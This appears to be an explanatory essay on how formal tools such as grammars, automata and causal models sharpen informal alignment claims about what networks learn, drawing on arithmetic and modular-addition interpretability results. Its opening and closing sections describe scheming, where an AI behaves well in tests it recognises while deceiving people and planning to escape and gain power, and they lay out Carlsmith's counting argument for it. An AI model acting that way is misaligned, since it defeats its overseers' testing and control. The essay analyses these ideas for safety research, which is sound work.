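# What formal descriptions of neural networks add to alignment arguments

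## Informal and formal claims about what a network has learned

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their builders and users intend. Arguments in the field often use claims about what a system has learned to predict what it will do in untested conditions. For example, people draw conclusions about danger from the claim that a model "runs on heuristics", "has a circuit for" lying, or "wants" to avoid shutdown. These claims are informal because their key words have no fixed definition. A formal description replaces the loose word with an exactly defined object, such as a grammar, an automaton or a causal model, so that people can prove or test what follows from it.

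A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units in layers. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The units' outputs for a given input are the network's activations. Training gradually changes the weights until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

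Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments or numbers). Attention heads copy information from one token's position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position separately. At the last position, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. A token whose logit is two points higher than another's is about 7.4 times as likely. Training on next-token prediction raises the probability of the token that came next in the text.

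A network generalises beyond its training data when it succeeds on inputs unlike the examples it was trained on. Many different rules can fit the same examples but give different answers on new ones. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. That rule works well on anglers' photographs but fails when the fish is in the sea.

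Developers can test a model only in situations they can stage, so safety arguments depend on how the model generalises to other situations. One much-discussed danger is scheming. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay sceptical of the idea, describes scheming as planning to escape and gain power while deceiving people about one's aims. A competent schemer would behave well in any test it recognised as a test, so good test results are weak evidence against scheming. Both sides of the dispute therefore rely on claims about what the network has learned.

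### The bag of heuristics

One informal claim is that a model is only a bag of heuristics, so it has no goals. A heuristic here is a simple rule or tendency that a network applies, and the thought is that a collection of narrow rules can't contain an aim that the rules serve. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a post defending the heuristics view, quotes a more careful version from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) look to Shah like "a grab bag of heuristics that correlate well with obtaining high reward". Shah expected the heuristics to become more general in stronger systems, but he still didn't expect them to separate neatly into an objective, a model of the world and a search procedure.

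Some of the best evidence for the view comes from arithmetic, where a short exact algorithm exists and a network might have learned it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four language models dating from 2021 to 2024 on problems such as "226 − 68 =". They used activation patching to find the parts that produce the answer. The researcher records the activations on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", then runs "226 − 68 =" with one component's activation replaced by the recorded one, and measures how much probability shifts from 158 to 38. A few attention heads and most of the MLPs mattered. When everything outside this circuit was frozen at its average activation, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured using the logit of the correct answer.

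Inside the later MLPs, some 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% responded to at least one pattern that a person can name. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B becomes active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first operand. Many neurons each add a little to the logit of 158, and together they raise it above the others, but no single neuron computes the answer.

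Knocking out all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that the pattern covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and generally lowered it less on other problems. The model's errors also fit this picture. More neurons applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but their combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker. An exact carrying procedure would not fail in that way. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Mitchell (2025) saw similar evidence in networks trained on narrow domains such as Othello, chess and mazes, along with some evidence for genuine internal models of those domains.

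Later work has complicated the arithmetic case. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two of the same models, along with Llama3.1-8B, and described a definite algorithm. In their account, a model represents a number as a point on a generalised helix. One coordinate grows with the number, and others go round circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The model then adds numbers by adding angles, as a clock hand at nine moves on five hours and points to two. A single circle gives an imprecise answer, since 12 and 14 lie close to 13 on it. The one-layer transformer described in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gets a sharper result by combining several circles with different periods.

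In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the helices of the two addends to the last position, MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later MLPs convert it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the angles, and they allow that this "Clock" may be one method among several. It may also be compatible with the heuristics account, since a neuron that responds to sums ending in 3 can be described either as a heuristic or as reading the period-10 circle.

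The rules are also less narrow than the word "heuristic" suggests. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found that three Llama-3 models each use a small core of the same neurons for symbolic sums, word problems and Python code. When they copied those neurons' activations from a format in which the model had succeeded into one in which it had failed, they corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction.

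### From heuristics to goals

The claim about goals does not follow from the arithmetic evidence, even if that evidence is accepted in full. One reason is that the word "heuristic" has no agreed meaning. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* defines it as a "local, interpretable, and simple function" learned from the training data. Boolean operations, arithmetic, lookup tables and the matrices that turn tokens into activations all qualify. The paper acknowledges that the right definition is uncertain and that, if the bag can hold unlimited heuristics, basically anything can be broken down into them.

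*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) makes that concession precise by proving that every feedforward network of ReLU units computes exactly the same function as some decision tree. (A ReLU outputs a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.) On any given input, each unit is either on or off, and with that pattern fixed the network reduces to a linear formula. The branches of the tree test which units are on, and each leaf holds the matching formula. So "it is only if-then rules" is true of every such network, including any that plans, and it excludes none of them unless it also limits the number of rules. A network with a hundred units can have up to 2^100 patterns, roughly 10^30.

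The claim also doesn't specify which inputs it covers. Nikankin and colleagues used problems with two operands and numbers up to about 1,000, in models that read each of these numbers as a single token. They traced the circuits on problems that the models got right, and they warn that models which read numbers digit by digit might work differently. A statement about "the model" covers far more, including long conversations and situations that no one has tested.

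It is just as unclear what would count against the claim. The neuron-level version would have failed if knocking out the "150 to 180" neurons had hurt every subtraction equally. But no result could refute the slogan as long as its defender may relabel any planning procedure as more heuristics.

The weakest part of the claim is the inference from a network being a bag of heuristics to its having no goals, because this depends on what "goal" means and the claim doesn't define it. *Against LLM Reductionism* grants that language models are pattern matchers in a sense, and the post on heuristics expressly allows that heuristics might carry out search or planning. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* starts from behaviour instead. Success at long, difficult tasks requires pursuing a target around one obstacle after another, and from the outside this looks like wanting,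 whatever machinery produces it. If having a goal means behaving like that, the network's internal structure doesn't settle whether it has one. If it means containing a separate representation of the desired outcome, a bag of heuristics might lack one.

### Languages, automata and causal models

Computer science and statistics already have exact terms for such claims. A formal language is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet. For example, the strings over the alphabet {a, b} with an even number of b's form a language that includes "abba" but not "ab". A grammar is a set of rules that determines which strings belong to a language, or how likely each string is. One way to define "heuristic" exactly is to treat heuristics as grammar rules.

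A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a machine with finitely many states that reads a string symbol by symbol and accepts or rejects it. Its definition specifies the alphabet, the states, the starting state, the accepting states, and the next state for every state and symbol. Two states are enough for the language above: Even, which is both the starting state and the only accepting state, and Odd. Reading "a" leaves the machine in its current state, and reading "b" moves it to the other state. On "abba", the machine goes through Even, Even, Odd, Even, Even and accepts. On "ab", it ends in Odd and rejects.

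The claim that a network recognises the same language as this DFA covers strings of every length, so a wrong answer on any one string refutes it. It also implies that one bit of memory is enough for the task, however long the string.

Two mechanisms can still agree on every input and differ inside, and causal models tell them apart. A causal model is a set of variables, each of them an input or a function of the others, in which one can force any variable to a chosen value. Take a whole number A, a sum S = A + 5, and a label P that is "even" or "odd" according to S. With A = 3, S is 8 and P is "even". An intervention forces S to 9 and leaves the other rules alone, so P becomes "odd" while A stays at 3. (Merely observing that S is 9 would tell an onlooker that A is 4.)

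A rival model could ignore S and set P to the opposite of A's parity. Because 5 is odd, it would produce the same P as the first model for every A. But if S is forced to 9 while A is 3, the rival's P remains "even". Activation patching intervenes on a network in this way. Causal abstraction is a relation between a simple algorithm and a network that requires matching interventions on both to have matching effects.

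### Explication and its risks

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, lists four criteria that the new concept can meet to varying degrees: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Temperature is a good replacement for "warm" because what feels warmer usually has a higher temperature, thermometers make the word's use exact, and temperature appears in physical laws that could not be stated in terms of "warm". Simplicity matters least and mainly breaks ties. The new concept can also be less similar to the old one if that makes it more fruitful. Ordinary speakers once counted whales as fish, but biologists excluded them because a concept of fish without whales was more useful for research.

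Explication can also show that a word has two meanings. Carnap separated two senses in which evidence E confirms a hypothesis H. The probability of H given E may exceed some threshold, P(H | E) > t, or E may raise the probability of H, P(H | E) > P(H). Evidence that raises the probability of a hypothesis from 1% to 10% confirms it in the second sense, but not in the first if the threshold is 90%. Confusing these senses had led to the absurd result that every statement confirms every other. "Goal" may be similarly ambiguous between a pattern in behaviour and a part of a mechanism.

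Nikankin and colleagues in effect explicated "heuristic". They count a neuron as implementing a heuristic if the problems that activate it most overlap with the problems the heuristic covers by more than a threshold of 0.6. This definition is exact, and it is fruitful because it helps predict which problems the model will do worse on when neurons are knocked out. It is less clear how similar the definition is to the informal concept, since the researchers identified the patterns by eye and acknowledge that they may have imposed human categories on the model.

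There is a serious case against formalising early. Peter Strawson objected that explicating a concept changes the subject and leaves the philosophical problem unsolved. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear once that vagueness is removed. His reply is less reassuring in safety, where a theorem about the wrong property would not reduce the danger. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, identify a deeper tension between two demands on a formalisation, that it be faithful to its target and that it reveal something new about it. They add that exactness for its own sake can obscure what was clear before. Working scientists may also not need formal definitions yet. Sharkey and colleagues report that "feature", a central term in interpretability,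 still has no satisfying definition, and that even confused concepts can be useful in practice.

*Research agenda*, a post on formalising abstractions of computations, is more hopeful, and cites information theory and causality as vague ideas that people have formalised. The post treats a computation as a set of memory states and a step function. A simplified description is consistent if simplifying the state and then taking a step gives the same result as taking the step and then simplifying. This definition is exact, but it allows useless descriptions. If every state of the parity automaton is merged into one, each step leads from that state back to itself, so the description is consistent but no longer tracks parity. At the other extreme, the full computation is a consistent description of itself but simplifies nothing.

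Evaluating any formal claim about a network therefore requires answering four questions. The first is what the claim excludes; the merged automaton and the decision tree of unlimited size exclude nothing. The second is which inputs it covers: the training data, every string up to some length, or every string. The third is whether anyone can run a test that could refute it. The fourth is whether other explanations pass the same tests. For example, researchers have used interventions to support both the bag of heuristics and the Clock as explanations of addition in GPT-J.

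## Heuristics as rules of a formal grammar

In January 2025, the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob proposed treating heuristics as grammar rules, at the start of a series of posts called *My January alignment theory Nanowrimo*. In this view, each heuristic is itself a small grammar, and a network's behaviour can result from combining many of them. Vaintrob distinguishes two ways of combining small grammars, AND and OR, and links them to how widely a network generalises.

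### Rules and contexts

Vaintrob's example is a grammar with two rules for strings of lowercase letters. The first is that a "u" must follow every "q". The second is the spelling rule "'i' before 'e' except after 'c'", which here only forbids "ei" without a "c" directly before it. A string belongs to the language if it satisfies both rules.

| String | "u" follows every "q" | "ei" only inside "cei" | In the language |
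|---|---|---|---|
| abc | yes | yes | yes |
| quie | yes | yes | yes |
| ei | yes | no | no |
| qie | no | yes | no |
| qei | no | no | no |

Each rule is itself a grammar, and is more permissive than the two rules joined by AND. Of the five strings, the first rule accepts "abc", "quie" and "ei", and the second accepts "abc", "quie" and "qie". The language contains only "abc" and "quie", which both rules accept. AND therefore takes the intersection of the sets, so adding a rule can never enlarge the language.

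Grammars can also be combined with OR. A grammar that accepts any sentence of good English or good French is the union of two smaller grammars. Vaintrob calls these subgrammars, because the larger grammar accepts every string they accept. A string must satisfy every rule to belong to the language, but satisfying one subgrammar is enough. Rules also apply to every string, whereas the French subgrammar is irrelevant to an English sentence.

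People use the word "heuristic" for both rules and subgrammars, but the two support different predictions about untested inputs. A rule that a network has learned constrains its output on new inputs too, while a subgrammar constrains it only in the right context. A model's honesty, for example, might be a rule or might be limited to a context such as conversations that look like tests, and its results on those tests would be the same in either case.

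### What adding logits does

Language models give probabilities, so the rules need a graded version. Vaintrob softens a rule so that each violation halves the probability of acceptance. With both rules softened, "quie" keeps an acceptance probability of 1, "ei" and "qie" drop to 1/2, and "qei" to 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. One can generate text from such a grammar by proposing strings at random and keeping each with its acceptance probability. A transformer's choice of the next token is equivalent to proposing tokens at random and accepting each with a probability proportional to the exponential of its logit.

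If one rule gives a token the logit L1 and another gives it L2, adding the logits multiplies the acceptance probabilities, because exp(L1 + L2) = exp(L1) × exp(L2). For "qei", each of the two violations contributes ln(1/2), or about −0.69, and the exponential of the total is 1/4. If either rule gives a token a very negative logit, the sum is also very negative, so addition behaves as an AND. Addition is also one of the operations that take a neural network the least compute.

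The same sum can behave as an OR. Suppose an English grammar gives a probability of 10^−20, which is a logit of about −46, to any completion with non-Latin letters, and a Russian grammar does the same to any completion with non-Cyrillic letters. An English completion then gets roughly 0 from the English grammar and −46 from the Russian one, for a total of −46. A Russian completion has the same total, and a completion that mixes the alphabets totals −92. Only the differences between logits matter, so we can add 46 to every total. This puts English and Russian at 0 and the mixture at −46, so the combined grammar accepts English or Russian.

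This works only because the penalties are finite. If each grammar rejected the other alphabet absolutely, the sum would reject everything. When several soft rules carry equal penalties, their sum is proportional to the number of violations, and the cutoff determines how the rules combine. A cutoff that allows no violations gives AND, and one that requires a string to satisfy at least one rule gives OR. Cutoffs in between give votes, in which a string must satisfy, for example, at least five of nine rules.

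Vaintrob doubts that large language models literally add a Russian model to an English one. They more likely switch languages early in the computation, so that both languages can use the same circuits for subjects such as mathematics.

"Logit" can also mean log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). In *Logical Activation Functions*, Lowe, Earle and colleagues treat a neuron's activation as the log-odds that a feature is present, and derive separate operators for AND and OR. Adding log-odds computes neither. For example, if two independent events each have probability 1/2, their log-odds are both 0, and the sum is 0, which corresponds to a probability of 1/2. The probability that both occur is 1/4, and the probability that at least one occurs is 3/4.

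Adding log-odds pools evidence instead. Vaintrob's follow-up post, *logits log odds and loss for parallel circuits*, compares circuits to well-calibrated forecasters with independent information. If two of them each give odds of 2:1 on an event that started at even odds, the best combined forecast is 4:1. Vaintrob calls this picture "not a theorem" and expects it to break down once the model or its features become at all complicated.

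### Memorisation as an extreme OR

An OR can have any number of pieces. At the extreme, every sentence in the training data is a subgrammar that accepts only that sentence, and the network has memorised the list. Unlike a rule, this list covers no strings that the network hasn't seen. Vaintrob infers that the less a network relies on context-dependent ORs, the more widely we should expect it to generalise.

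Pure memorisation is easy to detect, because the network will do no better than chance on held-out examples. Intermediate cases are harder to detect, such as a network that divides its inputs into many small groups and learns a separate subgrammar for each, which generalises only within that group. Such a network can do well on held-out examples from groups that appeared in training, so a good test score doesn't rule out heavy dependence on context.

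### Modular addition as a sum of circuits

Vaintrob's main example from real networks is addition modulo a fixed number p. As a language, it consists of the three-token strings "a b c" in which a and b are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and c is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 113, there are 113² = 12,769 such strings, one for each pair of a and b. Networks trained on some of these strings can learn to complete the rest.

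They do so with several circuits in parallel. Each circuit places the numbers around a circle, like the circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark described in language models, and has its own frequency k, which sets how far apart consecutive numbers lie. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) summarises the standard account, in which each circuit adds cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) to the logit of each candidate answer c. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer.

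Adding frequencies widens the gap between the right answer's score and the wrong answers' scores. With a modulus of p = 7 and only frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answers score 0.62. With frequencies 1 and 2, the right answer scores 2 and the highest-scoring wrong answers score 0.40. With all three frequencies, the right answer scores 3 and every wrong answer scores −0.5.

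Some networks use a less reliable circuit, which Zhong, Liu and colleagues named the "pizza" in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). They found it in one-layer transformers whose attention they had fixed in advance. The circuit averages the two numbers' positions on the circle instead of adding their angles. Its contribution to the logit has an extra factor, |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, which shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite points. On a circle of twelve numbers, for example, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, so the network can't tell from the average alone that the first pair sums to 8 and the second to 10.

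According to Vaintrob, a pizza circuit on its own gets about a third of inputs wrong. Vaintrob likens the circuits to fallible witnesses whose majority verdict is right. The error rate may be higher in trained networks. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a network with p = 59, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, an error rate of about two-thirds. Accuracy was 91.4% with three circles and 100% with six.

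Even on Vaintrob's figure, a majority vote alone doesn't explain near-perfect accuracy. If nine independent circuits are each right with probability 2/3, and all the wrong votes go to the same answer, the majority is wrong whenever four or fewer circuits are right. This happens with probability (1 + 18 + 144 + 672 + 2,016)/3^9 = 2,851/19,683, or about 14.5%. Real networks get essentially every sum right with three to ten circuits.

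The argument therefore needs the further premise that wrong votes are scattered and weaker. If p is 113 and each wrong vote goes to one of the 112 wrong answers at random, three right votes out of nine nearly always win. The error rate drops to about 0.2%, even counting ties as errors. Vaintrob notes that the logits behind wrong votes tend to be smaller than those behind right ones.

A circuit's errors follow a pattern, although Vaintrob treats them as random. The pizza circuit fails on pairs that lie nearly opposite each other on its circle. The vote can still work, because it depends on different circuits failing on different inputs, and a pair that lies opposite on one circle usually doesn't on another.

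*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the voting account for two-layer networks. The proof assumes that each frequency has the same number of neurons, with equal strength and with phases (the starting points of their waves) that balance out. It also assumes that neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. That substitution seems harmless, because a ReLU network trained with p = 23 kept 100% accuracy when the researchers replaced the ReLU with squaring. Replacing it with a cube, which lacks squaring's symmetry, cut accuracy to 3.6%, about chance.

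Under these assumptions most of the noise cancels, but false peaks remain at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5 with p = 23, the correct answer, 8, scores 10.5 (up to a common scale), the wrong answers 6 and 10 score 4.75 each, and all others score −1. Some wrong votes therefore reinforce one another, but the network is still right because they add up to less than the votes for the correct answer.

### The same sum read as an AND

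*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) interprets the same circuits as intersecting sets of candidate answers, by analogy with the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13, the first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists. A frequency in a network narrows the candidates in a similar but approximate way. It favours a group that lie close together on its circle, and the groups for different frequencies share little except the right answer.

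McCracken and colleagues also proved that, if each circuit contributes a cosine at a randomly chosen frequency, the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their bound implies that six random frequencies have at least a 90% chance of scoring the right answer more than 0.6 above every wrong answer, where the maximum score is 6. For a modulus of a million, thirteen frequencies are enough for a lead that is the same fraction of the maximum score.

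Vaintrob reads a sum of cosines as a vote among fallible circuits, while McCracken and colleagues read the same sum as a set of joint constraints. The arithmetic and the network's performance on new inputs are the same under both readings. Counting a network's ORs therefore can't predict how widely it generalises unless something else determines how to describe the network.

Removing parts of the network gives a more useful test. In a comment under *logits log odds and loss for parallel circuits*, Vaintrob explains that removing a part loses only the inputs it handled if separate parts handle separate inputs, but makes errors more common everywhere if parallel circuits all contribute to every answer. In the post's example, three independent circuits, each with odds of about 100:1, together give an error rate of around one in a million, and removing one raises it to around one in 10,000. When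 Nikankin and colleagues knocked out arithmetic neurons, the damage was concentrated on the problems those neurons covered but not confined to them, so the neurons seem to lie somewhere between the two cases.

### What counts as a building block

The ambiguity in modular addition arises for any finite language, which can be described as either an OR of single strings or an AND of exclusions. A string belongs if it matches any string on the allowed list, or equivalently if it differs from every forbidden string. With p = 113 there are 1,442,897 possible three-token strings, so one can describe modular addition as an OR of 12,769 strings or as an AND of 1,430,128 exclusions. A network that had memorised its training data could likewise count as a pure AND, with no context-dependent parts, and still fail on all inputs outside that data.

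The distinction between AND and OR needs a restriction on what can be a building block. Vaintrob suggests that the blocks should be "local", a deliberately informal term meaning roughly that a program can check a string by reading it symbol by symbol and updating a hidden state. Taken literally, this excludes very little, because a program with a large enough hidden state can store the whole string and check it at the end. Even a grammar that accepts only correct proofs of some theorem would qualify.

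Limiting each block to a few states, which makes it a small DFA, would not fix this, because the number of states doesn't separate rules from memorisation either. The "q" rule needs three states and the "ei" rule needs four. A DFA for modular addition with p = 113 needs 229: a starting state, 113 to record the first number, 113 to record which answer the pair requires, one accepting state and one failure state. A DFA for a table that assigns a random answer to each of the 12,769 pairs also needs no more than 229 states, because all of the memorised information is in the transitions between them.

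A workable restriction would have to measure the length of the update rule when written out. Vaintrob moves toward this by treating a grammar as more complicated when its update is more complicated. Predicting a network's behaviour would also require knowing which of several rival grammars training tends to select.

### How loss divides among subgrammars

In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) fix the grammar in advance, which avoids the problem of choosing a description. They train transformers on text from probabilistic context-free grammars, which build strings by replacing placeholders, with a set probability for each replacement. For example, "sentence" may become "subject verb object", and "subject" may become "the" followed by a noun.

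They define two kinds of subgrammar. An inner subgrammar generates everything that can fill one placeholder, such as all possible subjects. An outer subgrammar keeps only some of the replacement rules and so generates a simplified version of the whole language. Only the outer kind matches Vaintrob's use of the word, since its strings all belong to the full language. An inner subgrammar generates only part of a string, and the full grammar combines such parts by placing them side by side, not by AND or OR.

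Their central theorem concerns a model's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over the grammar's strings of ln(P/Q), where P is the string's true probability and Q is the model's. The theorem states that this loss is the sum of the losses on the top-level inner subgrammars, plus a term for any fixed text between them. This holds because a language model's probability for a string is the product of its probabilities for successive tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, whose terms can be grouped by the subgrammar that generated each token.

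Suppose a grammar's strings have two letters, each "a" or "b" with equal probability. If a model assigns the correct probabilities to the first letter but gives "a" a probability of 90% as the second, its total loss is 0.51, all from the second subgrammar. If it makes that mistake only when the first letter was "a", the loss is half as large, because the loss on a subgrammar is an average over the contexts in which the subgrammar occurs.

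The theorem requires a known grammar and a model that predicts from left to right, but it assumes nothing about the model's internals. A simpler formula gives each subgrammar one fixed loss, weighted by how often the subgrammar occurs. This formula also requires the strong assumption that the model is "context insensitive", meaning that it makes the same predictions for a subgrammar wherever it appears.

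On that assumption, recursion magnifies errors. For example, if a grammar's sentences are "x" with probability p and otherwise a parenthesized pair of smaller sentences joined by "and", the loss is proportional to 1/(2p − 1). Lowering p from 0.9 to 0.6 therefore quadruples the loss.

The version for outer subgrammars is the closest of these results to Vaintrob's OR. If 70% of a language's sentences are English and the rest French, the loss is 0.7 times the loss on English plus 0.3 times the loss on French, plus a term for getting the proportions wrong.

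Schulz and colleagues found that the loss on all subgrammars fell in parallel in transformers with at most four layers, whereas children master small subgrammars before the sentences that contain them. The decomposition allows parallel learning but doesn't imply it. Schulz and colleagues prove that parallel learning does follow if a training step that improves performance on one subgrammar never makes it worse on the others. They believe their networks meet this condition, but they haven't checked. Cagnetta and Wyart had earlier found that learning happened in distinct stages, but their grammars had no recursion and their models predicted only the last token. The order of learning may therefore depend on the task as much as on the network.

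None of this shows that a network contains a separate part for each subgrammar. The decomposition holds for any left-to-right model, including a lookup table. Schulz and colleagues did not look for separate parts, but they compared activations across two-layer networks that started from different random weights. Attention activations were more similar when the networks were first trained on one subgrammar for 20 passes through the data (0.303, against 0.249 without this step, on a scale from 0 to 1). That measure can't identify which features the networks share.

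Low loss is also weak evidence that a network has learned a rule in full. One of their transformers reached very low loss on nested parentheses, where every opening parenthesis in every string must have a partner. Its predictions stayed accurate when the researchers lengthened the text with more shallow groups, but got worse as the nesting deepened, even though the correct predictions were the same in every case. The network had learned the rule reliably only for shallow strings, but deep nesting is rare in text from this grammar, so the errors added little to the loss.

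## Which rule training selects: simplicity and counting arguments

When several rules fit the training data, something besides the data must determine which one a network learns. Researchers call this an inductive bias. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses the term only for a preference among models that all fit the training data perfectly.

People often describe the bias by saying that training finds the simplest rule, or the rule followed by most networks that fit the training data. Neither description predicts anything without a measure, meaning a way to score simplicity or to weight each network when deciding what "most" do. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that any predictor corresponds to some assignment of description lengths, so every predictor favours simplicity in some sense.

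### Two rules for the same sentences

In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) studied a case where the measure is explicit. They trained small transformers from scratch on five datasets, each of which fits two rules. The hierarchical rule depends on how words group into phrases, and the linear rule depends only on word order. For example, "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" becomes a question when "does" moves to the front. This fits both rules because "does" is the main clause's auxiliary verb and also the first auxiliary in the sentence.

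| Dataset | Hierarchical rule | Linear rule | Sentence that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| English questions | Front the main clause's auxiliary | Front the first auxiliary | My walrus who doesn't sing does move |
| German questions | Front the main clause's auxiliary or modal | Front the first auxiliary or modal | Ihr Molch, der gegessen hat, kann lächeln (Her newt, which has eaten, can smile) |
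| Active to passive | Front the object | Front the second noun | The zebra upon the yak confused your orangutans |
| Past to present tense | Verb agrees with its subject | Verb agrees with the most recent noun | My zebras by the yak swam |
| Simple agreement | Verb agrees with its subject | Verb agrees with the most recent noun | My zebras by the yak swim |

A network that follows the linear rule scores 100% on ordinary test sentences and 0% on a generalisation set of sentences like those in the last column.

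The researchers compared five training objectives. In language modelling, the network predicts every token, including those of the original sentence, from the tokens before it. In sequence-to-sequence and prefix language modelling, it predicts only the output, such as the finished question. In classification it predicts a single label, such as which auxiliary to move to the front, and in cloze completion it fills in missing words. Almost all the networks were nearly perfect on ordinary test sentences, but only language modelling gave high accuracy on all five generalisation sets.

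Even language modelling averaged only about 76% on English questions and on tense, over five runs with different random starting weights. Some runs reached 100%, so chance differences between runs also affected the outcome. On English questions, no setting of the other objectives averaged more than 60%. At some settings, prefix language modelling matched language modelling on German questions and passives, so a network doesn't always have to predict the original sentence to learn the hierarchical rule.

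A network can also contain a rule that it doesn't follow. Ahuja and colleagues took a language model early in its training on English questions, when it got only 30% of the generalisation set right. They froze its weights and searched for attention heads to switch off. When they used 1% of the generalisation set to guide the search, the remaining subnetwork scored 100% on that set. When they searched for a subnetwork that did well on the training data and badly on the generalisation sentences, they found one that behaved exactly like the linear rule. The same searches in untrained networks did no better than chance, so pruning alone can't have created the two rules.

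Both subnetworks persisted while the whole network's behaviour moved towards the hierarchical rule. The linear subnetwork disappeared when the researchers added training examples that contradicted the linear rule. In networks with one attention head per layer, the searches on average found neither subnetwork, even though these networks generalised slightly better than networks with four heads per layer.

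### Simplicity with a fixed measure

To explain why language models preferred the hierarchical rule, Ahuja and colleagues wrote grammars for simple agreement and compared them using Bayes' rule. A grammar's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood. The prior is the probability that a random process produces the grammar by choosing the number of placeholders, the number of replacement rules for each, and the contents of each rule. Longer grammars therefore have lower priors. The likelihood is the probability that the grammar generates the training data.

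The hierarchical grammar is context-free, so it can reuse one set of noun-phrase rules wherever a noun phrase occurs. The linear grammar is regular, which means that it builds sentences one word at a time from left to right, as a finite automaton would. For comparison, a "flat" grammar lists every sentence type in the data, and a "one-state" grammar lets any word follow any other. The data consist of sentence types such as "determiner, singular noun, intransitive verb", with 120 types in a diverse dataset and 12 in a small one. These are the natural logarithms of the probabilities:

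| Grammar | Prior (120 types) | Likelihood | Posterior | Prior (12 types) | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| Flat | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −281 | −30 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −51 | −121 | −172 |

The flat grammar fits best because it spreads its probability evenly over the types in the data. With 12 types, its log-likelihood is 12 × ln(1/12), or about −30. But it has to list every type, which gives it the lowest prior.

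On the diverse data, the linear grammar fits slightly better than the hierarchical one, but it needs 63 rules instead of 38. The linear grammar's log-likelihood is higher by 23 but its log-prior is lower by 252, so the hierarchical grammar is more probable by a factor of e^229, or about 10^99. On the small dataset, the one-state grammar has the highest posterior. The transformers' behaviour matched these results. Transformers trained on the diverse data chose the hierarchically correct verb nearly 100% of the time, while those trained on the small dataset did so about half the time, showing no preference for either rule.

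This is a real prediction, because the measure could have favoured the wrong grammar. Ahuja and colleagues call "move the first auxiliary" a much simpler explanation of how to form questions, and it is simpler when stated in plain English. This linear rule is more complicated only when written as a grammar that has to generate whole sentences. Language models also have to generate whole sentences, which may be why the training objective mattered.

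The evidence is still limited. The comparison used only two datasets, and the researchers claim a correlation, not that the networks contain the grammars. The ranking stayed the same under all 49 settings of the prior that they tried, but its margin depended on how compactly they had written the grammars. After an automatic search for shorter versions, the hierarchical grammar's lead on the diverse data fell from 229 to 67.

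### The counting argument for scheming

The same problem arises for goals, since a model could behave well in training for many different reasons. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes a common way of reasoning about such cases: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines this argument for schemers, which in Carlsmith's sense are models that seek high reward in training as part of a plan to gain power later for themselves or other AIs. It has four steps:

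1. Non-schemers need fairly specific goals to score well. If training rewards collecting gold coins, the model must want gold coins, something that closely accompanies them, or the reward itself.
2. Schemers can have almost any long-term goal, such as maximising paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, because scoring well in training would help them pursue it later.
3. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers that score well.
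4. Other things equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer.

Step 2 applies only to models that understand their situation and care about what happens after the period that training rewards. It also assumes that scheming works, for example because scoring well keeps a model's goal unchanged. Carlsmith finds it fairly likely that some advanced systems will understand their situation, but is much less sure about the other conditions.

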